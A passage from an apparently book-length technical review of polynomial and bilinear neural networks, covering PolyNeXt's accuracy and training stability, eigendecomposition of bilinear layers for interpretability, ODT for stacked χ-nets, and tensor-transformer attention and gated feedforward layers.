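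For combining channels, PolyNeXt uses the layer

W_o((W_a x) * (W_b x)),

where x is the list of channels at one position. W_a and W_b each turn x into a list of weighted sums, the element-wise product multiplies the two lists, and W_o takes weighted sums of the results. If a and b are matching rows of W_a and W_b, one unit computes ⟨a, x⟩⟨b, x⟩. For example, if x were two neighbouring pixels and both rows were (1, −1), the unit would compute (x₁ − x₂)², the exclusive-or that detects an edge.

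A PolyNeXt layer is mathematically close to SPAM. Any product of two weighted sums can be written as the difference of two squared weighted sums, so one layer is a factored polynomial of degree 2, with two of SPAM's squared terms for each unit. Unlike SPAM, PolyNeXt stacks many of these layers and takes pixels as input instead of named features.

One way PolyNeXt combines positions is convolution, with two filters running in parallel. The fine filter covers a 3×3 patch of positions. The coarse filter takes every second position in a 9×9 patch, so it captures the surroundings. The layer reverses the channel order of one output and then multiplies the two outputs, so each product combines two different channels. A large product therefore requires both a particular detail and particular surroundings. Removing the coarse filter lowers accuracy by 0.5 points.

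The other way is attention, in which each position takes a weighted average of information from all the others. The weights depend on how well one position's query vector q matches another's key vector k. In ordinary attention they are proportional to the exponential of the scaled match, while PolyNeXt makes them proportional to

(s⟨q, k⟩ + 1)⁴,

where s is a learned number. In both cases the layer divides by the total so that the weights add up to 1. If the scaled matches are 0, 1 and 2, the polynomial gives weights of about 1%, 16% and 83%, and the exponential gives 9%, 24% and 67%. The polynomial has one odd property. Because the power is even, a very negative match also gets a large weight, which never happens with an exponential.

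This oddity seems to do little harm. Putting the exponential back into the smallest attention model lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points, while replacing the whole layer with standard attention lowered it by 1.3 points. Most of the layer's benefit therefore comes from its other changes, which are using the same weights for queries and keys and adding small convolutions that bring in local detail.

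### Keeping products from exploding

Networks that use products are much harder to train than networks that use ReLU. If each layer squares its input, 2 becomes 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then more than 4 billion. The seventh squaring exceeds the largest number that standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can hold. An input of 0.5 shrinks towards zero just as fast. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so it causes neither problem. The 26-million-weight PolyNeXt has 130 multiplicative layers before its final classifier, and the largest PolyNeXt has 192.

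Wang and colleagues argue that this instability, rather than a lack of expressive power, had held polynomial networks back. Earlier designers avoided it by using fewer, wider layers, which limits the degree of the polynomial. PolyNeXt uses several techniques to make deeper networks possible.

LayerNorm, the most familiar of them, takes a list of numbers, subtracts their average and divides by their spread, which brings every list to a standard scale. PolyNeXt applies it after each product that combines channels and after each convolution block.

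A second device limits how much each layer can change its input. Instead of replacing x, a layer adds a fraction of its output f(x):

y = x + σ(λ) · f(x).

The factor σ(λ) = 1/(1 + e^(−λ)) always lies between 0 and 1, and training adjusts λ. PolyNeXt groups its layers into cells. Before training, the factor in the small and medium-sized models is 0.50 in the first layer of a cell and falls to 0.03 by the eighth, so the network starts close to one that passes its input along unchanged. After training, σ(λ) is constant and can be multiplied into the layer's weights, so it doesn't add an activation function.

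Each cell also receives the outputs of the two cells before it, which gives the training signal a shorter route back through the network. Finally, Wang and colleagues changed the training procedure. For example, they increased dropout gradually, because a constant rate sometimes produced values that the computer could not represent.

They tested these choices on the smallest convolutional model, which has 6.4 million weights and an accuracy of 80.2%. GELU, in the last three rows, is a smooth version of ReLU.

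| Change to the model | Effect on accuracy, points |
|---|---|
| Add instead of multiplying | −22.3 |
| Start the scaling factors at 1 | −12.8 |
| Use wider cells with a third as many layers | −1.5 |
| Take input only from the previous cell | −0.6 |
| Apply GELU to one factor of each product in the convolution layers | −0.4 |
| Apply GELU to both factors | −0.6 |
| Apply GELU after the product | −1.0 |

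The starting size of the scaling factors matters much more than the formula used to compute them. Replacing σ(λ) with a free parameter that started at the same value lowered the score by only 0.5 points.

Adding an activation function makes the network worse, even though it gives the network more kinds of function to work with. Wang and colleagues explain this by how products learn. The slope of a·b with respect to a is b, so each factor learns in proportion to the other. GELU is almost flat for very negative inputs, which blocks learning there, and applying it after the product blocks both factors at once. The order of the last three rows fits this explanation. But the researchers designed the rest of the network to suit products, so the result doesn't mean that activation functions hurt ordinary networks.

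### Accuracy at equal size

The closest comparisons are with ConvFormer and CAFormer, two ordinary networks built on the same MetaFormer template. ConvFormer uses only convolutions, and CAFormer uses attention in its last two stages. Wang and colleagues compare networks of equal size trained only on the same ImageNet photographs. Arithmetic is measured in billions of operations per image.

| Network | Weights, millions | Arithmetic | Images per second | Accuracy, % |
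|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyNeXt, convolution | 26 | 4.8 | 1,032 | 83.9 |
| ConvFormer | 27 | 3.9 | 2,325 | 83.0 |
| PolyNeXt, convolution | 40 | 8.5 | 657 | 84.7 |
| ConvFormer | 40 | 7.6 | 1,369 | 84.1 |
| PolyNeXt, convolution | 57 | 12.6 | 474 | 84.9 |
| ConvFormer | 57 | 12.8 | 975 | 84.5 |
| PolyNeXt, attention | 26 | 5.3 | 917 | 84.3 |
| CAFormer | 26 | 4.1 | 1,807 | 83.6 |
| PolyNeXt, attention | 41 | 9.3 | 580 | 84.9 |
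| CAFormer | 39 | 8.0 | 1,019 | 84.5 |
| PolyNeXt, attention | 57 | 13.3 | 447 | 85.2 |
| CAFormer | 56 | 13.2 | 761 | 85.2 |

PolyNeXt wins or ties every comparison. At about 26 million weights, it leads by 0.9 points, or 450 of 50,000 photographs, which is too many to attribute to the choice of test images. But it also does 23% more arithmetic at that size. At the largest size, where the arithmetic is nearly equal, the lead falls to 0.4 points for convolution and disappears for attention.

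Another experiment better isolates the effect of the products. Wang and colleagues took CAFormer, which has 26 million weights, and replaced only the layers that combine positions with their own polynomial layers. They kept the rest of the design, the training procedure, the model size and the amount of arithmetic the same. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. So the polynomial layers are about as good as the ordinary ones, and most of PolyNeXt's lead comes from the rest of its design, such as its greater depth.

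The training procedure doesn't seem to explain PolyNeXt's lead. ConvFormer gained only 0.1 points from PolyNeXt's regularisation, and CAFormer lost 0.3 points under PolyNeXt's full procedure. The convolutional PolyNeXt lost only 0.2 points when trained with ConvFormer's optimiser.

Depth makes PolyNeXt slow, because a graphics processor has to finish one layer before it can start the next. The 26-million-weight convolutional model processes fewer than half as many images per second as ConvFormer. The 57-million-weight ConvFormer runs at about the same speed as this PolyNeXt and scores 84.5% instead of 83.9%. The attention version of PolyNeXt, also with 26 million weights, is slightly slower than the 39-million-weight CAFormer and 0.2 points less accurate. But PolyNeXt uses 14 to 30% less memory according to the measurements, although the figure in the paper's text is 30 to 45%.

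Comparing models of equal size trained on equal data is the right way to test whether products can replace activation functions, but it leaves out the best image models, which have far more weights and train on far more images. CoCa, a Google model with about 2.1 billion weights and billions of extra training images, reached 91.0% on ImageNet in 2022. PolyNeXt's best result is almost six points lower, but its largest version has less than 3% as many weights, so it is still unclear how well polynomial networks would do at CoCa's scale.

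Polynomials have improved greatly on the smaller images of CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues' best low-degree factored polynomial classified 66% of them correctly, while a PolyNeXt with 5.5 million weights gets 97.1%. ResNet18 gets 94.4%, and the best published networks get about 99%.

PolyNeXt also performs well on unfamiliar images, which is surprising because polynomial regression extrapolates poorly. On photographs that other networks tend to misclassify, the largest attention version is correct 49.2% of the time, compared with 45.6% for the matching CAFormer. It also leads by 2.2 points on sketches, though CAFormer is slightly better on blurred or otherwise corrupted images. LayerNorm may be part of the reason, because it stops the products from growing without limit when an input is unusual.

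### Normalisation and the fully polynomial version

LayerNorm also means that the main PolyNeXt models are not really polynomials. It gives the same output, (−1, 1), for the lists (1, 3) and (100, 300), because it divides by a spread that depends on the input. A polynomial can't behave like this, since any non-constant polynomial's output grows without limit as its inputs grow in some direction. PolyNeXt's attention layers also divide by a total that depends on the input, and the 2023 networks used a similar kind of normalisation.

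Replacing every multiplication with addition lowers the network's accuracy by 22.3 points, to 57.9%. Wang and colleagues call this a catastrophic failure, and it does show that products are essential to the design. But LayerNorm is the only non-linear operation left in the altered network, which would otherwise be a linear model of the pixels. ResNet18 without activation functions reached only 20.5% accuracy, so LayerNorm seems to provide a good deal of non-linearity by itself.

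To test what products can do alone, Wang and colleagues trained versions in which every LayerNorm divides by a fixed number. During training, the network estimates the average and spread of the values at each grid position over many images. Afterwards these are constants, so normalising a value x becomes Ax + B, which has degree 1. They treat the division in the attention layers similarly, so the trained network uses only addition and multiplication.

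| Version | Weights, millions | With LayerNorm, % | Fully polynomial, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 6.4 | 80.2 | 78.3 |
| Attention | 6.5 | 80.9 | 78.0 |
| Convolution | 26 | 83.9 | 82.7 |

PolyNeXt's 82.7% is the most important result for polynomials here. It comes from an actual polynomial in the 150,528 pixel values of a colour photograph, and it is only 0.3 points below the ConvFormer of about the same size and above ConvNeXt-T's 82.1%. The previous best fully polynomial network, a version of MONet, reached 77.7%, but with only 10.3 million weights. PolyNeXt's 6.4-million-weight version beats it by 0.6 points, compared with 5.0 for the larger version. Removing LayerNorm lowers accuracy less as the convolutional network grows, but no fully polynomial result exists for the 40- and 57-million-weight models.

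This version is meant for encrypted computation. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data that it can't decrypt, so a hospital could send an encrypted scan to an outside company and get back an encrypted diagnosis. These calculations can use addition and multiplication, but division, square roots and activation functions take far more computation. MONet was also designed with this use in mind. Wang and colleagues have not yet run PolyNeXt on encrypted images.

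### What can a person read?

In principle, one can expand the fully polynomial version and list the coefficient of every product of pixel values. Each multiplicative layer can double the degree. With 130 such layers and one more product in the final classifier, the convolutional network with 26 million weights can have a degree of 2¹³¹, or about 2.7 × 10³⁹. The number of possible terms in a polynomial of that degree in 150,528 pixel values has about 5.2 million digits.

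These are upper limits. The small scaling factors shrink the terms of very high degree, so on typical photographs the network may behave like a polynomial of much lower degree. Cheng and colleagues leave open what degree a task like this needs. But even a polynomial of degree 2 would have 11.3 billion terms for each category, far more than anyone could read.

Expanding the polynomial would not help much with analysis either. In a degree-2 polynomial, the coefficient of x₁x₂ gives the interaction between those two features for every input. In a polynomial of enormous degree, the same coefficient describes the interaction only near the input where every feature is zero, because elsewhere higher-degree terms also affect the interaction. The derivatives of an ordinary network with a smooth activation function give the same kind of local information at any chosen image, so at this depth a polynomial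 has little advantage over an ordinary network.

In the abstract of the 2023 paper, Chrysos and colleagues nevertheless credit polynomial networks with "improved interpretability", and in the text they cite SPAM as evidence that such networks can be powerful and interpretable. But Dubey and colleagues, who developed SPAM, had already called Π-nets "non-interpretable" because the polynomials have a high degree and take raw images as input. They also consider networks in the tradition of Ivakhnenko typically uninterpretable, because their interactions are of very high order.

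Dubey and colleagues are right about this. SPAM is readable because it has a low degree and uses features with names, such as "brown leg", whereas the 2023 networks have degree 256 and take pixels as input. The 2023 paper also argues that adding activation functions to a polynomial network removes its interpretability, but its networks contain max pooling and normalisation, which break the polynomial form in the same way.

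The MONet paper makes a more defensible claim about interpretability. Cheng and colleagues also cite SPAM on this point, but their own example is learning differential equations from data. They report that their model can recover polynomial equations in symbolic form, whereas an ordinary network would not reveal them. SINDy does well in the same setting. Recovering such equations doesn't make the ImageNet version of MONet any easier to interpret.

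Wang and colleagues built PolyNeXt to find out whether image networks need activation functions, and to make networks that can run on encrypted data. Both goals depend on which operations the network uses. Neither requires anyone to understand what the network has learned, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that PolyNeXt is interpretable.

A single layer is much easier to analyze than the whole network. In the first stage of the 26-million-weight model, a channel-combining layer has 72 inputs, so each output is a weighted sum of at most 2,628 products of two inputs, and the weights can be used to identify the largest interactions. But the inputs are channels that the network has learned, and the network has 65 such layers, each preceded by a convolution that multiplies the channels again.

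## Bilinear layers, whose weights can be analysed directly

The PolyNeXt layer that combines channels is a bilinear layer, which multiplies two linear projections of its input element by element. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, argued that such layers are much easier to analyse mathematically than ordinary ones, although they are not linear. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed a practical method for analysing them. (An MLP is a feedforward network.) The method rewrites a trained layer exactly as a sum of squares, ranked by size. For images, each square corresponds to a picture that a person can look at.

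### From weights to a sum of squares

A bilinear layer computes P((Wx) * (Vx)), where W, V and P are matrices of weights. If w and v are matching rows of W and V, one unit computes

⟨w, x⟩⟨v, x⟩ = Σⱼ Σₖ wⱼvₖxⱼxₖ.

Now pick one output of the layer, such as the score for the digit 3, or any weighted combination of outputs. Pearce and colleagues call this an output direction. It is a weighted sum of the units' products, so we can add up their coefficients in a single table Q and write the output as

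xᵀQx = Σⱼ Σₖ Qⱼₖxⱼxₖ.

An expression of this kind is called a quadratic form. As in SPAM, only the sum of Qⱼₖ and Qₖⱼ matters, so we can make the table symmetric. To do this, split Q into two parts,

Q = ½(Q + Qᵀ) + ½(Q − Qᵀ),

where Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns swapped. The first part is symmetric. In the second, the entry for (j, k) is minus the entry for (k, j), so the two cancel for every input and we can drop that part.

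A symmetric table has an eigendecomposition. An eigenvector of Q is a direction v that Q only stretches, so that Qv = λv, and the stretching factor λ is its eigenvalue. For a symmetric Q, all the eigenvalues are real numbers, and one can choose eigenvectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. The output then becomes

xᵀQx = λ₁⟨v₁, x⟩² + λ₂⟨v₂, x⟩² + …

SPAM also represents a polynomial as a sum of squares, but its vectors don't have to be perpendicular like the eigenvectors of Q. Keeping only the few eigenvalues of largest magnitude gives the closest approximation to Q with that many squares.

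The product x₁x₂ makes a good example. A single unit with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) computes it, and the symmetric Q has ½ in both off-diagonal entries and 0 on the diagonal. Multiplying this Q by (1, 1) gives (½, ½), so the eigenvalue is +½. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (−½, ½), so the eigenvalue is −½. After scaling both eigenvectors to length 1, we get

x₁x₂ = ½((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½((x₁ − x₂)/√2)².

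For x = (5, 3), the two terms are 16 and −1, which add up to 15. A pure product of two different features always gives one positive and one negative eigenvalue of equal size.

The eigenvalues also give exact guarantees. If the input has length r, the output lies between r² times the smallest eigenvalue and r² times the largest, and some inputs reach each limit. Dropping every square whose eigenvalue is below δ in magnitude changes the output by at most δr². These bounds are easy to compute only because the condition is on the input's length. If each feature has its own range instead, finding the largest output is the NP-hard problem mentioned earlier.

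### Why ReLU layers resist this

A ReLU layer is linear as long as the same units are active (non-zero), but different inputs can activate different units. A layer with 512 units has up to 2⁵¹² (about 10¹⁵⁴) sets of active units, each with its own linear function. No single table like Q describes them all, so researchers usually run the network on data and study which units are active.

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) point out in *Weight-based Decomposition* that ReLU also makes it hard to regroup units into more meaningful combinations. If two units receive 3 and −2, applying ReLU to each and then adding gives 3, while adding first and then applying ReLU gives 1. In a bilinear layer, one can switch to any other set of directions and calculate the new coefficients exactly.

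Bilinear layers have a limitation of their own. Without constants, they contain only products of pairs, so x and −x give the same output and doubling the input quadruples it. Adding constants b and c fixes this, since

(Wx + b) * (Vx + c) = (Wx) * (Vx) + c * (Wx) + b * (Vx) + b * c,

which includes linear terms and a constant. The same analysis still applies if one treats the constant as an extra feature that always equals 1. Pearce and colleagues left the constants out of most of their models because this did not reduce accuracy.

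### Digits and clothes

The main image experiments use MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small greyscale images of clothes. The network turns the 784 pixels into 512 weighted sums, applies one bilinear layer, and computes the ten class scores as weighted sums of that layer's outputs. Each score is therefore a degree-2 polynomial in the pixels, the same model class that Cheng and colleagues fitted to MNIST by regression.

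Each eigenvector gives every pixel one weight, so one can draw it as a 28×28 picture, with positive weights in blue and negative ones in red. A person can then look at these pictures instead of a long list of coefficients.

For the digit 5, the eigenvectors with the two largest positive eigenvalues show the horizontal top stroke in slightly different positions, and the next two show the bottom part. The eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues mostly show evidence against a 5, such as a stroke that curves upwards at the top right. For the digit 4, the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue shows a stroke that would turn the 4 into a 9. Some eigenvectors for other digits look like the whole digit. On Fashion-MNIST, the eigenvectors look more like edge detectors, for example for the gap between trouser legs.

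The square makes an eigenvector behave like exclusive-or. An image that matches only the blue region or only the red region gives a large value, but in an image that matches both, the two matches cancel. This helps detect edges, but it also lets one eigenvector respond to two unrelated patterns, which can mislead a reader. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, an eigenvector for the digit 1 combined 1s at different slants. The strongest positive eigenvector for 1 responded most to three images of 4s. Pearce and colleagues expect that a negative eigenvector, which detects horizontal lines in the middle of the image, cancels this response. Looking only at the strongest positive eigenvector would give the wrong idea of how the model recognises a 1.

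Negative eigenvectors can decide a prediction. In one example, a badly drawn 5 matched the positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8 about equally well. The model classified it correctly only because the negative eigenvectors lowered the score for 5 less than the scores for 6 and 8.

Only a few eigenvectors matter much for accuracy. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, keeping 10 of the 300 for each digit reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. That leaves 100 pictures for the whole model, few enough for a person to look through. This figure is safer to rely on than the 2025 paper's, which is a drop of only 0.01% with "a handful" of eigenvectors. A drop that small would be a single image in MNIST's test set of 10,000, and the paper's plot of these drops goes no lower than 0.1%.

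The pictures are also fairly stable. When Pearce and colleagues trained the same network from different random starts, the top eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between runs, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. But the coefficients of the polynomials that Morala and colleagues extracted from ordinary networks changed greatly with the random start.

Eigenvectors must be perpendicular, which can hide simple features. Suppose a layer computes x₁² + ½(x₁ + x₂)², which uses two directions 45 degrees apart. The eigenvectors lie at 22.5 and 112.5 degrees from the x₁ axis, with eigenvalues of about 1.71 and 0.29, so neither of the original directions appears. The decomposition is still exact, but its parts may not be the easiest ones for a person to understand. The researchers judged for themselves how interpretable the pictures were, and did not ask people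 to predict a model's choices, as Dubey and colleagues did.

### Noise in training, and faults visible in the weights

Without regularisation, many eigenvectors gave large weights to pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely have any ink, because the model had learned accidental patterns in a few unusual training images. Adding random noise to the training images removed most of these weights and made the eigenvectors look more like digits. Moderate noise also improved accuracy. As the noise increased from none to a level that heavily distorted the digits, the five models scored 97.6%, 98.1%, 98.1%, 97.8% and 97.2%.

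Weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced the number of eigenvectors that mattered. The main text of the 2025 paper says that noise also reduced this number, but measurements in its appendix show that noise increased it. Dropout made little difference to the pictures.

Pearce and colleagues then used the weights to design masks, faint patterns that make the model misclassify a digit when added to the image. People normally find such patterns by running the model many times and adjusting the image, but the researchers calculated them from the eigenvectors without running the model. Adding a picture of a 3 would also activate other eigenvectors, so they solved for a pattern that matches one chosen eigenvector and has no overlap with the others in a set of ten.

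The resulting masks did not look like digits, but they reduced accuracy much more than the same masks with shuffled pixels, and they more often made the model answer with the intended digit. The masks worked even on a model trained with noise. On a model trained without noise, changing only the edge pixels was enough.

The model's reliance on edge pixels is a small-scale version of the asthma problem in the pneumonia study. A person inspecting the model saw that it relied on something irrelevant and could show that this mattered. The fault was hard to detect from accuracy alone, since the model trained without noise scored 97.6%. But a mistaken medical pattern is much harder to notice than a digit classifier's use of the corners, and classifying these digits is a simple test for any method.

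Pearce and colleagues also ran a test whose correct answer they knew in advance. Stephen Casper had published a challenge to work out the rule behind a trained image classifier, which output yes if an image resembled a particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. Earlier solvers had needed several methods, the original data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same rule and found one large eigenvalue, 0.19, while the next largest in magnitude was −0.04. The eigenvector for 0.19 was a picture of the handwritten 1.

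This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the rule suits the method. Squaring gives the same output for a pattern and its negative, so one eigenvector describes the rule almost exactly. The method also can't analyse Casper's original network, which has ordinary activation functions.

### "Not good" in a small language model

In language models, the numbers that enter a layer usually mean nothing individually, as Alves and Vicente found with their 884,736 curves, so an eigenvector over them would be no easier to read. A one-layer model partly avoids this problem, because its outputs are scores for words and one can trace its inputs back to words.

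In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues trained such a model on TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple English. For the word "swim", compared with other verbs, one positive eigenvector responded to stories about aquatic animals, and a negative one responded to rain, puddles and baths. But the strongest positive eigenvector mixed two contexts, "love to" and putting on clothes, the second presumably because "swim" also begins "swimsuit". The researchers could also interpret individual interactions. In one part of the attention layer, 99 of the 100 strongest interactions that predicted a quotation mark combined a verb of speaking, such as "shout", with a comma or colon.

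Models with more layers require another way to interpret the directions. Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders for a six-layer model with 33 million weights. These networks rebuild each list of 512 numbers from about 30 of the 2,048 directions in a learned dictionary. People then label a direction by reading the passages where it is most active. Labels in this model include "dangerous actions" and "nervous / worried".

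One bilinear layer contains a circuit, a small group of connected features, that handles negation. Its output feature is active at words such as "not" and "never", and makes a positive word such as "good" or "safe" more likely to come next. For example, in a story where a mother tells her daughter to stay away from a ladder, the context suggests a word like "dangerous", but after "it was not", the next word should be "safe".

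The layer does this by multiplying. Features for negative contexts interact strongly with features for negation, but neither group has much effect by itself. The two largest eigenvalues in magnitude are 0.62 and −0.66, close to the equal and opposite pair that a pure product gives. When only the negative context is present, the two squared terms nearly cancel. When "not" is also present, the positive term grows and the output feature becomes active. A linear layer cannot compute this interaction, which here can be found in the weights.

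The two squares are only a rough summary of the circuit. Their sum has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activity overall. When the feature is active, the correlation is 0.76, so the sum accounts for about 58% of the variation in those cases. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example, but they also tested the approach more broadly on three language models with 33, 162 and 335 million weights. For most output features, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 when the feature was active.

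These correlations depend heavily on the dictionary. The researchers trained five dictionaries for the same layer, each for twice as long as the one before. The average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the usual measures of dictionary quality changed by only about 10%. The longest-trained dictionary still left about 15% of the variation in the layer's outputs unexplained. So although the layer's weights determine the interactions exactly, a person can interpret them only through a separate network that is learned from data and only approximately correct, which gives up part of the advantage of analysing the weights directly.

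### The cost in accuracy

Modern language models often use layers that are almost bilinear. SwiGLU and ReGLU multiply two projections, but first apply an activation function to one of them. Pearce and colleagues compared bilinear, SwiGLU and ReGLU layers in six-layer models trained on TinyStories. The table shows the loss, where lower is better.

| Training | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
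| Same number of passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

When trained on the same data, the bilinear model gives the correct next token a probability about 1.6% lower, on average, than the SwiGLU model. The SwiGLU model reaches the bilinear model's loss with 6% fewer passes. With equal training time, the gap almost disappears because bilinear layers are faster to compute, though a faster implementation of the other layers could restore the gap. These stories use a simple vocabulary, so the result may not hold for general text.

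Researchers can also convert an existing model to bilinear layers. The activation function in SwiGLU is z/(1 + e^(−βz)), where β is usually 1. At β = 0 it becomes z/2, which is linear. Pearce and colleagues gradually reduced β to 0 in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, while training it on another 400 million pieces of text. Its final loss was 2.217, compared with 2.168 for a copy that had the same extra training but kept its activation function. The gap was still shrinking when training stopped.

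The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST experiments include no ordinary network for comparison. The bilinear model's 98.1% accuracy on MNIST is about the same as that of the feedforward network in Chen and colleagues' comparison and slightly below that of Cheng and colleagues' best polynomial regression. But MNIST is too easy to be a good test of how much accuracy is lost by using bilinear layers.

### Stacking the layers

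*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to several layers and provides a harder test, using greyscale versions of the images in SVHN, a collection of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. The network, called a χ-net (chi-net), stacks bilinear layers and adds a constant to each layer's input. With L layers, it is a polynomial of degree up to 2ᴸ.

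| Hidden layers | χ-net, % correct | ReLU network, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8 | 85.7 |
| 2 | 84.2 | 86.4 |
| 3 | 85.4 | 87.3 |
| 4 | 86.5 | 88.0 |

A linear model gets only 23% accuracy. House numbers can be light on dark or dark on light, which is probably why the brightness of a single pixel is such a poor guide to the digit. Squared terms handle this well, as they did in Casper's challenge, and one bilinear layer recovers most of what the linear model misses.

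Dooms and colleagues claim equal accuracy in their abstract, but the χ-net is 1.5 to 2.2 points behind the ReLU network at every depth, which means 12 to 16% more errors. They also note that ReLU networks gain from longer training while χ-nets sometimes do not, so more training might not close the gap. Neither network is strong by current standards, because convolutional networks exceed 98% on the colour version of SVHN.

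The single-layer method quickly becomes impractical when applied to several layers in turn. Each eigenvector of the last layer becomes an output direction for the layer before it, and each of those directions has its own set of eigenvectors. With 300 dimensions, two layers give up to 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors per digit, and three layers give up to 27 million.

Dooms and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called ODT, for orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation. It works in three steps:

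1. Starting from the input, rewrite each layer so that its outputs are perpendicular directions on the same scale, and move the remaining weights into the next layer. The network's predictions stay the same.
2. Starting from the output, calculate how much each direction inside the network contributes to the final scores, again using an eigendecomposition.
3. Remove the directions that contribute least.

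The second step matters because a layer can produce large outputs that later layers hardly use. When Dooms and colleagues decomposed each layer of a three-layer model separately, the effective number of directions at different points in the network ranged from 83 to 229. ODT reduced this number to between 2 and 13. They could remove about 70% of the directions without losing accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss.

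The algorithm also comes with a bound on how much removing directions changes the polynomial's coefficients, but not on how much it changes accuracy. ODT ranks directions using the weights alone, so it can keep a direction that real photographs rarely activate. Dooms and colleagues list taking the data into account as future work.

After decomposition, the first two layers were almost linear. About 90% of the size of their interactions came from products with the constant, which are weighted sums. Most of the non-linear computation happened in the third layer. The researchers could therefore treat the first two layers as linear and trace the third layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels. The resulting pictures look like typical digits.

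So the three-layer model is readable largely because it behaves much like a one-layer model. Consistent with this, the two extra layers add only 1.6 points of accuracy. The result is therefore weak evidence that one could read a network in which every layer relies heavily on multiplication, as PolyNeXt's layers may. Dooms and colleagues acknowledge that deeper models may contain complex interactions across layers that are harder to understand.

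Even in this model, the top few pictures don't always explain a decision. For one image of a 3 that looked rather like a 9, the strongest single contribution favoured 9, but the model still classified the image as a 3 because many small negative contributions counted against 9. A reader who saw only the largest contributions would have predicted the wrong digit.

ODT is also hard to apply to wide layers, because its running time grows with the fourth power of a layer's width and its memory use with the third. At the width of 256 used here, one layer's full table of interactions has about 17 million entries. At a width of 4,096, which is common in large language models, it would have 69 billion entries and take up about 275 gigabytes in standard 32-bit numbers.

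These methods have also had few independent checks, since the same small group of researchers produced most of the results. In *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) surveyed the use of tensors (arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions) in language models and counted only three substantive works on interpretability, including the one by Pearce and colleagues.

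## Polynomial language models

The bilinear layers in the previous section replace only the feedforward layers of a transformer. When Pearce and colleagues converted TinyLlama, they did not change its attention layers. Ordinary attention uses exponentials and division, so the converted model is still not a polynomial. A tensor transformer replaces both kinds of layer with products of linear maps. This raises the questions of how much accuracy the model loses and whether it becomes easier to understand.

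### Attention as a product of two patterns

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention layers match queries with keys as PolyNeXt's do, but between tokens instead of image positions. Each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. The information a token passes on is called its value, a linear projection of its list of numbers. The standard way to turn the matches into weights is softmax, which uses exponentials and division.

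Bilinear attention has no softmax. In the version that Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) use in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, each token has two queries and two keys, and the layer multiplies the two matches:

Σⱼ ⟨q, kⱼ⟩ ⟨q′, kⱼ′⟩ vⱼ.

For a whole text, the model computes two tables of matches and multiplies them element-wise. Each match is a product of two linear projections of the input, so it has degree 2. The product of two matches has degree 4, and multiplying by the value, also a linear projection, gives degree 5.

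Suppose three earlier tokens have first matches of 2, 1 and −1 and second matches of 3, 0 and −2. Multiplying each token's two matches gives weights of 6, 0 and 2. The third token gets a positive weight because both of its matches are negative. Bilinear weights can also be negative, and they don't have to add up to 1, so they can't be read as shares of attention. In experiments described later in this section, Riggs finds that bilinear attention spreads over more tokens than softmax attention does.

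*Ambitious Mech Interp w/ Tensor-transformers on toy languages*, a project proposal, describes a model trained on an artificial language, which shows how this affects a reader. A table computed from the model's weights shows which word tends to follow which, such as "sees" following "alice" 70% of the time. The language also has four rules that skip over words, such as "at" following "big" if "beach" came shortly before. Two of these rules stand out as positive entries in the table of matches. The other two are negative entries, which raise the probability of the right word only because a later step multiplies them by another negative number.

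Researchers had built language models from tensors before, mostly for other reasons. Tarasov and colleagues describe one that represents a sentence as a product of its word vectors. They also describe several attempts to rewrite attention so that it takes less computation, and warn that one of these, multi-linear attention, was compared with a transformer of a different depth and width, which may account for some of the reported savings.

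### Feedforward layers that are nearly bilinear

The feedforward half of a tensor transformer has been tested for longer. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) compared ordinary feedforward layers with gated ones, which include SwiGLU, ReGLU and the bilinear layer. A gated layer has three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer made the gated layers a third narrower to keep the number of weights and the amount of computation equal. All the models used softmax attention and were trained to fill gaps in web text. The table gives their loss on that task, where lower is better, and their scores on three sets of language tests after further training.

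| Feedforward layer | Loss | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD, % exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no gate | 1.677 | 83.80 | 72.76 | 83.18 |
| GELU, no gate | 1.679 | 83.86 | 72.98 | 83.09 |
| GLU (sigmoid on one projection) | 1.663 | 84.20 | 73.95 | 82.88 |
| Bilinear (no activation function) | 1.648 | 83.79 | 73.81 | 83.82 |
| ReGLU | 1.645 | 84.67 | 73.66 | 83.53 |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 | 84.36 | 74.56 | 83.42 |
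| GEGLU | 1.633 | 84.12 | 73.96 | 83.55 |

The bilinear layer achieves about 70% of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU, so most of the benefit seems to come from the multiplication. It scores best on SQuAD and worst on GLUE, but these scores vary by 0.2 to 0.4 points between identical runs, and Shazeer trained each full model only once. He offered no explanation for why gating helps.

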